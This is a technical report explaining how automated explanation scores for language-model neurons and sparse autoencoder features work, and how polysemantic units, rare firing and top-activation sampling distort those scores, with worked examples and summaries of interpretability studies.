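# How polysemantic and very sparse features distort explanation scores

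## How an explanation of a neuron or feature is scored

An explanation score measures how well a short description in plain language predicts the activity of one part of a neural network. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers. A neuron is one entry in such a list. Its value on a given token is its activation, and it "fires" on that token when the activation is above zero, or above a threshold that the researcher states. A person can check the explanation that a neuron fires on the names of musical instruments by reading examples, but can't do this for hundreds of thousands of neurons, so researchers now have one language model write explanations and another test them.

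### Neurons and sparse autoencoder features

Many single neurons are hard to describe because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. A neuron that responds to only one concept is monosemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples of polysemantic neurons. In Inception v1, a network that classifies images, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In a small language model that the team studied at the AI company Anthropic, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so a description of it would have to list them all.

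The leading hypothesis is that superposition causes polysemanticity. A layer of 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent more concepts than that if each concept has its own combination of neurons and the combinations overlap. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) points out that this helps only when the concepts are rare, since overlapping concepts interfere with each other when they occur together. If this is right, each neuron takes part in many concepts, and it would be better to describe the combinations than the individual neurons.

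A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find those combinations. It is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. For a token on which the layer's activations form the vector $x$, the SAE computes

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

The SAE learns the matrix $W_e$, the offsets $b_d$ and $b_e$, and the directions $d_i$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each $f_i$ is zero or positive. The SAE reconstructs the original vector as $\hat{x}$, a weighted sum of the directions. Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activation, which pushes the SAE to use only a few directions for any one token. An SAE feature is one entry in this learned dictionary, and $f_i(x)$ is its activation.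 Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a single layer of 512 neurons, using about 8 billion activation vectors.

A neuron and an SAE feature can be scored the same way, because each produces one number per token of input text. This report calls both "units", much as *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word for any single number that a network computes from its input.

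A unit's firing rate is the share of tokens on which it fires. Rates vary enormously between units, and they are usually tiny for SAE features because training penalizes activity. In one of the dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues, the main group of features centres on a rate of about one token in 100,000, and the team informally judged nearly all of that group interpretable. Features that never fire on the text examined are called dead. Of the 4,096 features in the dictionary that the team studied most closely, 168 were dead across 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. The team left both groups out of its further analyses.

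### From activating text to a predicted activation

Most later work follows a procedure that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published in May 2023 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, an older and fairly small language model, using two copies of the much larger GPT-4. One copy was the explainer, which writes a description of the neuron, and the other was the simulator, which tries to predict the neuron's activations from that description.

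The first step is to run a large amount of text through GPT-2 XL and record how strongly each neuron activates on each token. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) gives the amount as 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens, while the course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) give it as 50,000 examples. The procedure then selects the excerpts with the highest activations for each neuron.

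The explainer receives five of these excerpts as a list of tokens, each with its activation beside it. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the activations are whole numbers from 0 to 10. The explainer then writes a short phrase as the explanation, such as "legal terms and court case references". It is given excerpts with strong activations because, according to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues found them more useful for writing explanations than random ones.

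The simulator then receives the explanation and some new text, without the activations, and predicts a value between 0 and 10 for every token. Chen (2026) notes in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that GPT-4 had to do this from left to right, using only the text up to the current token. The method also uses the probabilities that the simulator assigns to its possible answers. OpenAI did not release these for GPT-4, so Cunningham and colleagues and Lee and colleagues used versions of GPT-3.5 as simulators instead.

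The last step compares the predictions with the true activations on new text, called the scoring set. The result is the simulation score.

A score can be low because the unit has no simple description, because the explainer failed to find one, or because the simulator misapplied a good one. Changing the format of the explainer's prompt can also change scores, even though the neurons stay the same. When Lee and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, as explainer, the plain text followed by a list of the most strongly activating tokens, the average score on randomly chosen neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. The new format made no significant difference with GPT-4 as explainer.

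### The correlation

The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between true and predicted activations. Write $a_t$ for the true activation on token $t$, $\hat{a}_t$ for the predicted one, and a bar for the average over the scoring set. Then

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}} .$$

The sums run over all tokens of all excerpts together, as Chen confirmed from OpenAI's released code and data. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations. Predictions with no linear relation to the activations score 0, and a negative score means the predictions tend to fall as the activations rise.

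Take an invented neuron that fires on musical instruments, the explanation "musical instruments and things used to play them", and a scoring set of eight tokens:

| | The | violin | and | its | bow | beside | the | drum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Product of deviations | 6 | 20 | 6 | 6 | −10 | 6 | 6 | 40 |

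The true activations average 2 and the predictions average 3, so the deviations on "drum" are 8 and 5, and their product is 40. The products in the bottom row add up to 80. The squared deviations add up to 104 for the true values and 120 for the predictions, so the score is $80/\sqrt{104 \times 120} \approx 0.72$. If the simulator had predicted zero for "bow", the score would have been 0.96.

Half of the numerator comes from "drum" alone. Correlation gives the most weight to tokens whose activations are far from the average, which for a usually inactive unit are the few on which it activates strongly. The absolute size of the predictions does not affect the score. If the simulator had predicted 4 wherever it predicted 8, the score would still be 0.72, because multiplying all predictions by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves $r$ unchanged.

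Bills and colleagues also had a more demanding test, called ablation scoring. The experimenter runs the subject model with the neuron's real activations replaced by the simulator's predictions, measures how far the model's output shifts, and compares that with the shift from replacing the activations with their average. This tests whether the explanation captures what the neuron does in the model, but it takes a lot of compute. Atkinson and Feucht report that the team found correlation a reasonable substitute and mostly used that.

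OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly. In a sample of 400 neurons from the released data, Chen found an average score of 0.160.

### What goes into the scoring set

The formula does not specify which text to score on, and the choice matters a great deal. Random-only scoring uses randomly chosen text, which has the advantage of testing the explanation on the unit's ordinary behaviour, including text where the unit does not fire. But most units fire rarely, so a small random sample may contain few firings or none.

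Top-and-random scoring mixes random text with text that activates the unit most strongly. Cunningham and colleagues used five 64-token fragments of each kind, and chose the random ones only from fragments in which the unit's activation varied. Atkinson and Feucht give two reasons why Bills and colleagues reported top-and-random scores as well as random-only ones. First, a representative sample is hard to get when a unit rarely fires. Second, a polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation of its whole behaviour, but one can still test whether the method explains its strongest activations. However, adding the strongly activating text makes the score penalise overly broad explanations too little.

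Two older measures, precision and recall, help show how an explanation is wrong. Precision is the share of predicted firings that are real, and recall is the share of real firings that are predicted. In the table above, the simulator predicted three firings, including both of the real ones, so precision is 2/3 and recall is 1. If the simulator were given the narrower explanation "drums" and predicted 8 on "drum" and 0 elsewhere, precision would be 1 and recall 1/2. The correlation would be 0.84, higher than for the broad explanation, even though the simulator would miss the weaker of the two real firings.

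The research group EleutherAI gives a more realistic example, a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" has high recall and low precision, while "stop after don't" has high precision and low recall. A correlation combines both kinds of error into one number, so two explanations can have similar scores even if one is too broad and the other too narrow.

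### From neurons to SAE features

Bills and colleagues designed this procedure for neurons, but it can also be applied to other units. They had already tried it on other directions in a layer, adjusting each direction step by step to raise its explanation's score. In layer 10, the resulting directions averaged 0.718 under top-and-random scoring, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons, according to Atkinson and Feucht. The comparison favours the directions because they were optimised for that score, but it still suggested that some directions are easier to explain than neurons.

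A few months later, Cunningham and colleagues scored SAE features almost exactly as Bills and colleagues had scored neurons, skipping any feature that varied in fewer than 20 of 50,000 fragments. Scores were mixed for the first five features in one of their dictionaries. The explanation "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, slightly worse than making no prediction.

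Bricken and colleagues made more changes. They used Anthropic's model Claude as both explainer and simulator, and scored each feature on 60 snippets of nine tokens, many of them drawn from across the feature's range of activation rather than only from the top. They preferred the Spearman correlation, which compares the rank order of the values rather than the values themselves, though the Pearson correlation led to almost identical conclusions. If Claude predicted the same value everywhere, the correlation was undefined, and they recorded a zero.

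The original simulation score is still used alongside newer tests that need less compute and check only whether a unit fires. *NeuronScope* (2026), a method for explaining polysemantic neurons, defines its score as the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations on held-out text. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) applies the same measure to SAE features, with Google's Gemini Flash as the simulator.

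This procedure can fail on real units in two ways. First, an explanation is normally a single short phrase, but a polysemantic unit has several concepts to describe. OpenAI listed this among the method's limitations from the start. Oikarinen and colleagues treat such a unit as an "or" of its concepts, so an explanation that names only one is too specific. The firings it predicts may all occur, but it misses every firing that belongs to the other concepts. Second, a unit that fires very rarely may be almost absent from the scoring set, leaving little or nothing for the predictions to match. Both problems can affect the same unit. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and on mentions of Los Angeles, together about one token in 10,000. An explanation that names only Socrates is wrong about the feature, but a random scoring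 set will probably contain neither name, in which case it cannot reveal the mistake.

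## What a single-concept explanation scores on a unit with several concepts

Suppose Zhang and Wang's imagined feature fires equally strongly on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles, and the scoring set contains thousands of each, in equal numbers, so that rarity is no longer a problem. If the simulator applies the explanation "Socrates" without error, the explanation misses half of the feature's firings and still scores about 0.71.

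### Concepts of equal strength

In the simplest version of the "or" model that Oikarinen and colleagues use, no two concepts occur on the same token, and the unit's activation is 1 when any of them is present and 0 otherwise. The explanation names one concept, and a perfect simulator predicts 1 on exactly the tokens where that concept occurs.

Let $p$ be the unit's firing rate and $c$ the share of its firings that the explanation covers. The simulator then predicts a firing on a share $cp$ of all tokens. Those are the only tokens on which the true and predicted activations are both 1, so their covariance is $cp - p \cdot cp = cp(1-p)$. A quantity that is 1 on a share $q$ of tokens and 0 on the rest has variance $q(1-q)$. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the two variances multiplied together gives

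$$r = \frac{cp(1-p)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\; cp(1-cp)}} = \sqrt{c}\;\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{1-cp}} .$$

Most units fire on a small share of tokens, so the second root is close to 1 and the score is about $\sqrt{c}$. An explanation that covers half of the firings scores 0.71, a quarter 0.50, and a tenth 0.32. For a unit that fires on 1% of tokens, the exact formula gives 0.705 for covering half, compared with 0.707 from the approximation.

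The square root appears because the score is a correlation, $r$, while the share of the variance in the true activations that the predictions account for, after the best possible rescaling, is $r^2$. When firings are rare, nearly all of the variance comes from the tokens on which the unit fires, so an explanation that covers a quarter of equal firings accounts for about a quarter of the variance, though its score of 0.50 could be misread as half. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found a related pattern in ResNet-50, an image classifier, where the ablation score had a clear quadratic relationship to the correlation.

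Bricken and colleagues' example from a language model responds to four concepts, including academic citations and Korean text. An explanation naming any one of them would score 0.50 if all four were equally common and equally strong. Geva and colleagues found a similar number of concepts in a small language model in 2020, with an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron, according to the Alignment Forum essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. With three equal patterns, the score would be 0.58. Both scores are far above the average of 0.160 that Chen found for neurons in GPT-2 XL. A neuron would need about 39 equal concepts for missed concepts alone to lower its score to 0.160. The pattern count and the average score come from different models, but it seems likely that something besides missed concepts is also lowering the GPT-2 XL scores.

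### Concepts of unequal strength

Real units rarely respond equally to everything they respond to. Let concept $k$ occur on a share $p_k$ of tokens and activate the unit with strength $s_k$, and let the explanation name concept 1. If all the concepts are rare, the average activation is small enough to ignore. The covariance is then about $p_1 s_1$, the variance of the predictions is about $p_1$, and the variance of the true activations is about $\sum_k p_k s_k^2$. The score becomes

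$$r \approx \sqrt{\frac{p_1 s_1^2}{\sum_k p_k s_k^2}} ,$$

the square root of the covered share of squared activation. Strength enters squared and frequency does not, so a concept that is three times as strong as another counts for as much as one that is nine times as frequent.

Suppose a unit fires with strength 10 on concept A, which occurs on one token in 1,000, and with strength 3 on concept B, which occurs on four tokens in 1,000. A contributes $0.001 \times 10^2 = 0.1$ to the sum and B contributes $0.004 \times 3^2 = 0.036$. An explanation that names only A scores $\sqrt{0.1/0.136} \approx 0.86$, although it covers only 20% of the firings. One that names only B covers the other 80% but scores 0.51. If B's strength were 1 instead of 3, naming only A would score 0.98 while still missing 80% of the firings.

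OpenAI said that an explanation scoring at least 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". On random text, however, a one-concept explanation that scores 0.8 covers 64% of the squared activation, which can come from a small minority of the times the neuron fires.

Oikarinen and Weng found a neuron in ResNet-50 that responds to several concepts, strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. They describe each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, and the weights are often uneven. For one neuron, the sum has weights of 2.12 for lemurs, 1.19 for beverages and 0.36 for mammals, plus a constant.

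### Three explanations of the same unit

An explanation of the unit with concepts A and B could be "A", "A or B", or a vague phrase that covers both and much else. The table gives each explanation's score on random text. Unless otherwise noted, the simulator predicts the same value on every token the explanation applies to.

| Explanation | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 1 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
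| "B" | 1 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| "A or B" | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| "A or B", with predictions of 10 for A and 3 for B | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Vague phrase that applies to twice as many tokens as the unit fires on | 0.50 | 1 | 0.59 |
| Vague phrase that applies to four times as many | 0.25 | 1 | 0.42 |

In the third row, "A or B" surprisingly scores slightly lower than "A", even though it fully describes when the unit fires. The explanation gives the simulator no basis for predicting lower activations for B than for A. Since B is more common, most of the simulator's predictions are then much too high relative to the few for A, which matter most. This lowers the score slightly more than identifying B raises it.

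A small difference between the simulator's predictions reverses the order. "A or B" scores higher once the prediction for B is below about 94% of the prediction for A, and predictions of 10 for A and 5 for B give a score of 0.97. So an explanation such as "A, and more weakly B" would score well with a simulator that predicts less for B because of the words "more weakly". But with a cruder simulator, a researcher who writes several candidate explanations and keeps the highest-scoring one may discard the only complete one.

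The vague phrases score lower here, as they should, but how much lower depends on the unit. If a unit fires equally often and equally strongly on A and B, an explanation that names only one of them scores 0.71. A phrase that covers both but applies to twice as many tokens as the unit fires on gets the same score.

### One score, several possible causes

This tie is an instance of a general result. When both the activations and the predictions are only ever 0 or 1, the Pearson correlation depends on four counts: correct predictions of firing, false alarms, missed firings, and tokens on which there is neither a firing nor a prediction of one. Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proves that as the last count grows, the correlation approaches

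$$\sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}} .$$

A 2026 revision adds a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Ecologists had noticed the same limit earlier, when they measured how often two species occur together. They did not want a comparison of two meadow flowers to change when survey sites were added in swamps and cities, where neither flower grows. For a unit that rarely fires, ordinary text is like those added sites.

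Precision and recall are interchangeable in this formula. An explanation that misses half of the firings gets the same score as one that predicts twice as many firings as there are, and readers can't tell from the score which error occurred. The bias toward recall that EleutherAI describes in simulation scoring comes from top-and-random scoring, not from the formula.

A monosemantic unit with a correct explanation can score 0.71 too. The simulator may recognise only half of the tokens on which the concept occurs, perhaps because it knows the concept by its usual name and not by its rarer ones. Or it may recognise all of them and have no way to tell how strong each activation will be. If the strengths of the unit's firings have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a simulator that predicts the same value for every firing scores about

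$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (\sigma/\mu)^2}} ,$$

which is 0.71 when the standard deviation equals the mean. Nothing is wrong with the explanation as an account of when the unit fires. It leaves out how much.

Faint background activity can lower the score just as much. Suppose the unit with concepts A and B also has random activity on every token, with a standard deviation of 0.3, or 3% of its response to A. Because the unit is otherwise inactive on 99.5% of tokens, its variance without the noise is only about 0.136, and the noise adds 0.09. The score of "A" falls from 0.86 to 0.66. Even an explanation that predicts both concepts perfectly falls from 1 to 0.78. Neurons can have such background activity, whereas an SAE feature is exactly zero whenever it does not fire.

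These losses multiply together if they are unrelated. If an explanation names one of two equal concepts and the simulator recognises half of that concept's instances, the score is 0.50. A perfectly simulated explanation that names one of four equal concepts gets the same score.

The simulator's share of the loss can be large in practice. Oikarinen and Weng scored the same explanations for ResNet-50 with two models that match images to text. The average score was 0.377 with the stronger model and 0.296 with the weaker one. In terms of $r^2$, this drop is equivalent to losing almost two-fifths of what the explanations covered, even though the neurons and explanations were the same. For language, Atkinson and Feucht report that larger simulators did better in the work of Bills and colleagues, but the best still fell short of people who did the same task.

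One remedy is to measure the different kinds of failure separately. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) uses a language model to rate samples of ordinary text for whether the described concept is present, then computes several scores from the ratings. Responsiveness measures how far activations on text with the concept exceed activations on text without it. Purity measures whether the strongest activations are exclusive to the concept, and is low if unrelated text activates the unit just as much. Clarity tests whether text written to fit the description activates the unit. In the paper's examples, a description that caught the main concept of a polysemantic feature had low purity, while one that was too broad had both low purity and low responsiveness, although a correlation score could easily have been the same for both.

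Puri and colleagues also compared these measures with simulation scores for 1,000 randomly chosen neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Many neurons with high simulation scores had low purity. The top 10% by simulation score were barely better than the whole sample in clarity and responsiveness, and worse in purity. Selecting neurons by simulation score was therefore a poor way to find monosemantic ones, at least with these descriptions, which came from an explainer trained to do well on simulation.

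Purity can also miss a second concept. It ranks texts by how strongly they activate the unit, and penalises unrelated text only if that text activates the unit at least as strongly as some of the text with the concept. In the example, A activates the unit at 10 and B at 3, so the explanation "A" would have perfect purity even though the unit also responds to B.

### When the assumptions fail

The square-root results assume that firing is rare, but in a small example from Oikarinen and colleagues it is not. The inputs are six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron fires on the dogs and the cat. The explanation "dog" covers two of the three firings, so the approximation gives $\sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.82$. The exact formula gives 0.71 because the neuron fires on half of the pictures.

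When a unit fires often, vague explanations lose far more of their score than narrow ones. For a unit that fires on just under half of all inputs, an explanation that covers half of the firings scores 0.58, but one that predicts twice as many firings as there are scores only 0.04, because it predicts firing on almost every input and so its predictions hardly vary. Both scores match simulations by Oikarinen and colleagues, after conversion from their scale of 0 to 1. A missed concept and a vague phrase therefore score the same only when the unit fires rarely, as most SAE features do.

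The assumption that concepts never overlap matters less. If the unit fires with the same strength whether one concept is present or two, the formula still holds, as long as $c$ is the share of firings on which the named concept is present. Say A and B each occur on 2 tokens in 1,000, and they occur together on 1 of those tokens. The unit then fires on 3 tokens in 1,000, and the explanation "A" covers 2 of them, so it scores 0.82 rather than the 0.71 it would score without overlap. If the strengths add up when both concepts are present, the score rises further, to 0.87, because the strongest activations are then all on tokens the explanation covers. An explanation can therefore score well partly because the concept it names tends to appear alongside one it omits.

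The last assumption is that the scoring set is random text from some collection, and the covered share is a share of the firings in that collection. If the four-concept neuron is scored only on English text, the Korean text is excluded, and an explanation that names only academic citations rises from 0.50 to 0.58, although neither the explanation nor the neuron has changed. Adding text selected for strong activation changes the shares much more.

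### A verdict on the unit or on the sentence

It is reasonable to give a polysemantic unit a low score if the goal is to use units as labels, so that a firing indicates the presence of one nameable thing. The highest score a single-concept explanation can reach is the square root of the largest share of the unit's squared activation that any one concept holds. For four equal concepts this ceiling is 0.50, and a better explainer cannot raise it. But a measured score of 0.50 is not by itself evidence of such a ceiling, because the explainer may have named the wrong concept. For example, describing the unit above as "B" gives 0.51 when 0.86 was available.

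Someone who wants to know whether people understand the unit should judge it by the best description they can write, however many concepts that takes. Puri and colleagues take this view, allowing a feature to encode several unrelated topics as long as its description covers all of them. A low score for "Socrates" then shows only that the description is inadequate, which one can test by scoring "Socrates or Los Angeles".

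Oikarinen and Weng's results give an idea of how much of a low score comes from limiting an explanation to one concept. They scored explanations of ResNet-50 neurons on 10,000 randomly chosen images. Three earlier methods that give each neuron a single description had average scores between 0.09 and 0.19. Weighted sums of concepts, with an average of 4.7 concepts per neuron, reached 0.38 on the same neurons. *NeuronScope* also reports higher correlations in language models when it splits a neuron into several concepts.

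The methods in the ResNet-50 comparison differed in more than the number of concepts. The earlier methods focused on the images that activate a neuron most, and the weighted sums came from a model related to the simulator. With the weaker, unrelated simulator, the weighted sums still scored 0.30, against 0.17 for the best earlier method, so the relation between the models explains only part of the gain. The single descriptions therefore seem to have understated how well the neurons can be explained.

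Single-concept explanations had understated how well the neurons can be explained, but the neurons still don't look simple. A correlation of 0.38 corresponds to about 14% of the variance. Oikarinen and Weng believe that much of the remaining difficulty comes from the neurons themselves, which may have no simple description. That is plausible, but their experiment can't distinguish this from the effects of poor explanations and a poor simulator.

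A description with enough concepts would predict almost anything, so a researcher has to decide when another concept is worth the extra words. Oikarinen and Weng use up to ten concepts, and add one only if it raises the correlation on held-out images by more than 0.02. This rule is fairly strict when the correlation is already close to 1. If a description covers everything except one concept, that concept must hold about 4% of the squared activation to be added. In the version of the example where B has a strength of 1, adding B would raise the score only from 0.98 to 1, so the rule would leave B out even though it accounts for 80% of the unit's firings.

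## How the strongest examples hide a unit's other concepts

Oikarinen and Weng's rule leaves out a weak concept only after testing whether including it helps. The procedure that Bills and colleagues designed for language models may never test a weak concept, because the explainer works from a unit's strongest activations and half of the usual scoring set also consists of strong activations.

### Two selections that favour the same concept

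According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues took the examples for each explanation from the 20 strongest of 50,000 excerpts. The unit from the previous section fires with strength 10 on concept A (one token in 1,000) and with strength 3 on concept B (four tokens in 1,000). At 64 tokens per excerpt, the 50,000 excerpts contain about 3,200 firings on A and 12,800 on B, but all 20 of the strongest excerpts are there because of A. B appears in them only by chance, about once in every four excerpts, and the explainer could easily mistake its 3 beside A's 10 for noise.

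In real units, strength varies from one firing to the next, but this adds very few B examples to the strongest ones. Suppose the strengths follow exponential distributions that average 10 for A and 5 for B. Above a threshold $t$ there are then about $3200\,e^{-t/10}$ firings on A and $12800\,e^{-t/5}$ on B. The total is 20 when $t$ is about 51, and only half a firing of those 20 is on B, on average. B therefore accounts for about one in forty of the strongest firings, although it causes four-fifths of all firings.

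Drawing examples at random from all of the unit's firings would solve the problem for a common concept like B, but not for a rarer one. If a concept is behind 5% of firings, the chance that ten randomly drawn examples include it is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40 .$$

The explainer would probably need to see the concept at least twice to recognise a pattern, and the chance of that is 9%. With 40 examples, the chance of seeing it at least once rises to 87%, and the chance of seeing it at least twice rises to 60%.

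The scoring set also overrepresents A, because it too includes top excerpts. Suppose it has five top excerpts, each with one strong firing on A, and five random ones, and that both concepts otherwise occur at their usual rates. On average it contains 5.6 firings on A and 2.5 on B, whereas ordinary text has four firings on B for every one on A. The explanation "A" scores 0.98 on this set, up from 0.86 on random text, while "A or B" scores 0.92, up from 0.84. The incomplete explanation's lead therefore grows from 0.02 to 0.06.

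### The illusion in BERT

Two years before Bills and colleagues published their method, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google described this danger in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They studied BERT, an early language model that can summarise a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. They treated each number in the final layer as a neuron and looked up the ten sentences in a dataset that activated it most.

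In a set of Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meanings of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates, such as "On 15 September 1940". In a set of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone with only one of these datasets could have written a confident explanation, and more top sentences from the same dataset would probably have confirmed it.

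To find out how common this was, the team showed annotators sets of ten sentences from four datasets totaling about 625,000 sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-activating or randomly chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for 25 neurons and in 14% of 29 random sets. Across the four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

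The team also tried 33 random directions, arbitrary weighted sums of the neurons that there is no particular reason to expect the model to use. Both annotators found patterns in 82% of the top sentences for these. The paper gives no confidence intervals, as the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, and with samples this small the study could have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points between neurons and random directions. Still, a clear pattern in the top ten sentences is poor evidence that a unit represents that pattern, since an arbitrary direction produces one about as often.

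Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so those furthest out in any direction are often neighbours and share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the neighbours differ between datasets. Unusual sentences add to the effect. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted even when the team removed the furthest 10%.

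Neuron 221 might have three meanings, a single meaning that none of the three lists reveals, or none at all. The team did find some relationships that held across datasets. They sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. It did for roughly a quarter of neuron-word pairs within any one dataset, and for about 2% in all four datasets, far more than chance would produce. The exact rates may not carry over to SAE features, because BERT's neurons differ from the units in most scoring work: each summarises a whole sentence and is rarely zero.

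Scores for SAE features change with the dataset, but that alone doesn't show that the features have hidden concepts. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* scored features of the small language model Pythia-160M on four collections of text and found that about 3% of the variation in simulation scores came from stable differences between features. When the team kept the collection fixed and only redrew the activating examples, the estimate was still no better than zero. Randomly choosing different examples is therefore enough to reshuffle the scores, whether or not a feature has other concepts that appear only in some collections.

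### What the best-scoring explanations miss

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a high simulation score offers some protection against a mistaken explanation, using the highest-scoring explanations from Bills and colleagues. About 1,700 neurons in GPT-2 XL, or 0.6% of the total, had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and the team sampled 300 of these neurons.

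To measure precision for each neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and write a sentence around each, then checked whether the neuron fired. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for passages on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered them. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, so on average more than a third of the predicted firings did not occur and the explanations missed half of the real ones.

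If activations were only 0 or 1, an explanation with that precision and recall would have a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.50} \approx 0.57$ on ordinary text. Several things could explain the gap between this and 0.8. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a firing, so a faint one mattered as much as a strong one. The recall also depends on how many firings the team included in the test that the explanation doesn't cover, so it doesn't estimate how much of the neuron's ordinary activity the explanation covers.

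The original scoring set also contributes, because it contains so few examples that could prove an explanation wrong. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". In a test with equal numbers of each year, half of the explanation's predictions would be false. But if one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of five random excerpts does is about 0.5%, so the explanation will almost always get a perfect score. Explanations of SAE features can have the same fault. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight features whose explanations scored above 0.9 on an automated test, although the features never fired on new text written to match those explanations. For three of them, the way the new text began may be the reason.

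Among the 300 neurons, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Every neuron in the sample scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. The result shows that an explanation scoring 0.95 is no more reliable than one scoring 0.82, but explanations scoring 0.8 may still be better than those scoring 0.2.

The most direct evidence of hidden concepts is the firings that an explanation fails to predict. Most of these errors involved inputs that were unrelated to the explanation but formed coherent concepts of their own. Some, though, suggest a single concept that was badly described. A neuron explained as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" fired about as strongly on "drastic", "major" and "enormous", so it may respond to words for the size of something. Another neuron, explained as "days of the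 week", also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and failed to fire on names of days that didn't follow "on". "On" followed by a certain kind of noun might describe this neuron better than a list of two concepts.

### Sampling the whole range of activation

Bricken and colleagues had noticed that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in their top examples, and that other concepts appear only at lower activations. When they compared neurons with SAE features, they therefore divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 intervals of equal width and drew examples evenly from them. An annotator who did not know which units were neurons and which were features then judged whether each of 412 intervals, from 162 units, fitted the unit's overall explanation.

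Their automated version also drew examples from across the activation range. Claude wrote each explanation from 49 examples: ten from the top interval, two from each of twelve lower intervals, five chosen at random, and ten in which the unit's top tokens appeared in different contexts. The scoring snippets also came from across the range, so an explanation that covered only the strongest firings could lose points on the weaker ones.

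A common alternative is to sort the firings by strength and divide them into groups of equal size, such as deciles. For the unit with concepts A and B, equal-width intervals would supply equal numbers of examples of each, because all of A's firings fall in one interval and all of B's in another. Deciles would supply four examples of B for every one of A, the same ratio as in ordinary text. Neither method makes a rare concept more likely to appear if its firings are spread across all strengths. If such a concept makes up 5% of the firings, forty examples drawn by decile would miss it about 13% of the time, the same as forty random ones.

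Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, tested how the choice of examples affects explanations. They took more than 500 SAE features from Google's model Gemma 2 9B and showed an explainer 40 examples of each, taken from the strongest firings, at random from all firings, or evenly from the deciles of firing strength. A language model then used each explanation for two tasks. In detection, it judged whether a passage makes the feature fire. In fuzzing, it judged whether the marked words in a passage are the ones on which the feature fires. The test used 100 passages with firings, ten from each decile, and 100 without.

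| Source of the explainer's examples | Median detection score | Median fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest firings | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random firings | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Evenly from deciles | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| None (a random explanation) | 0.51 | 0.51 |

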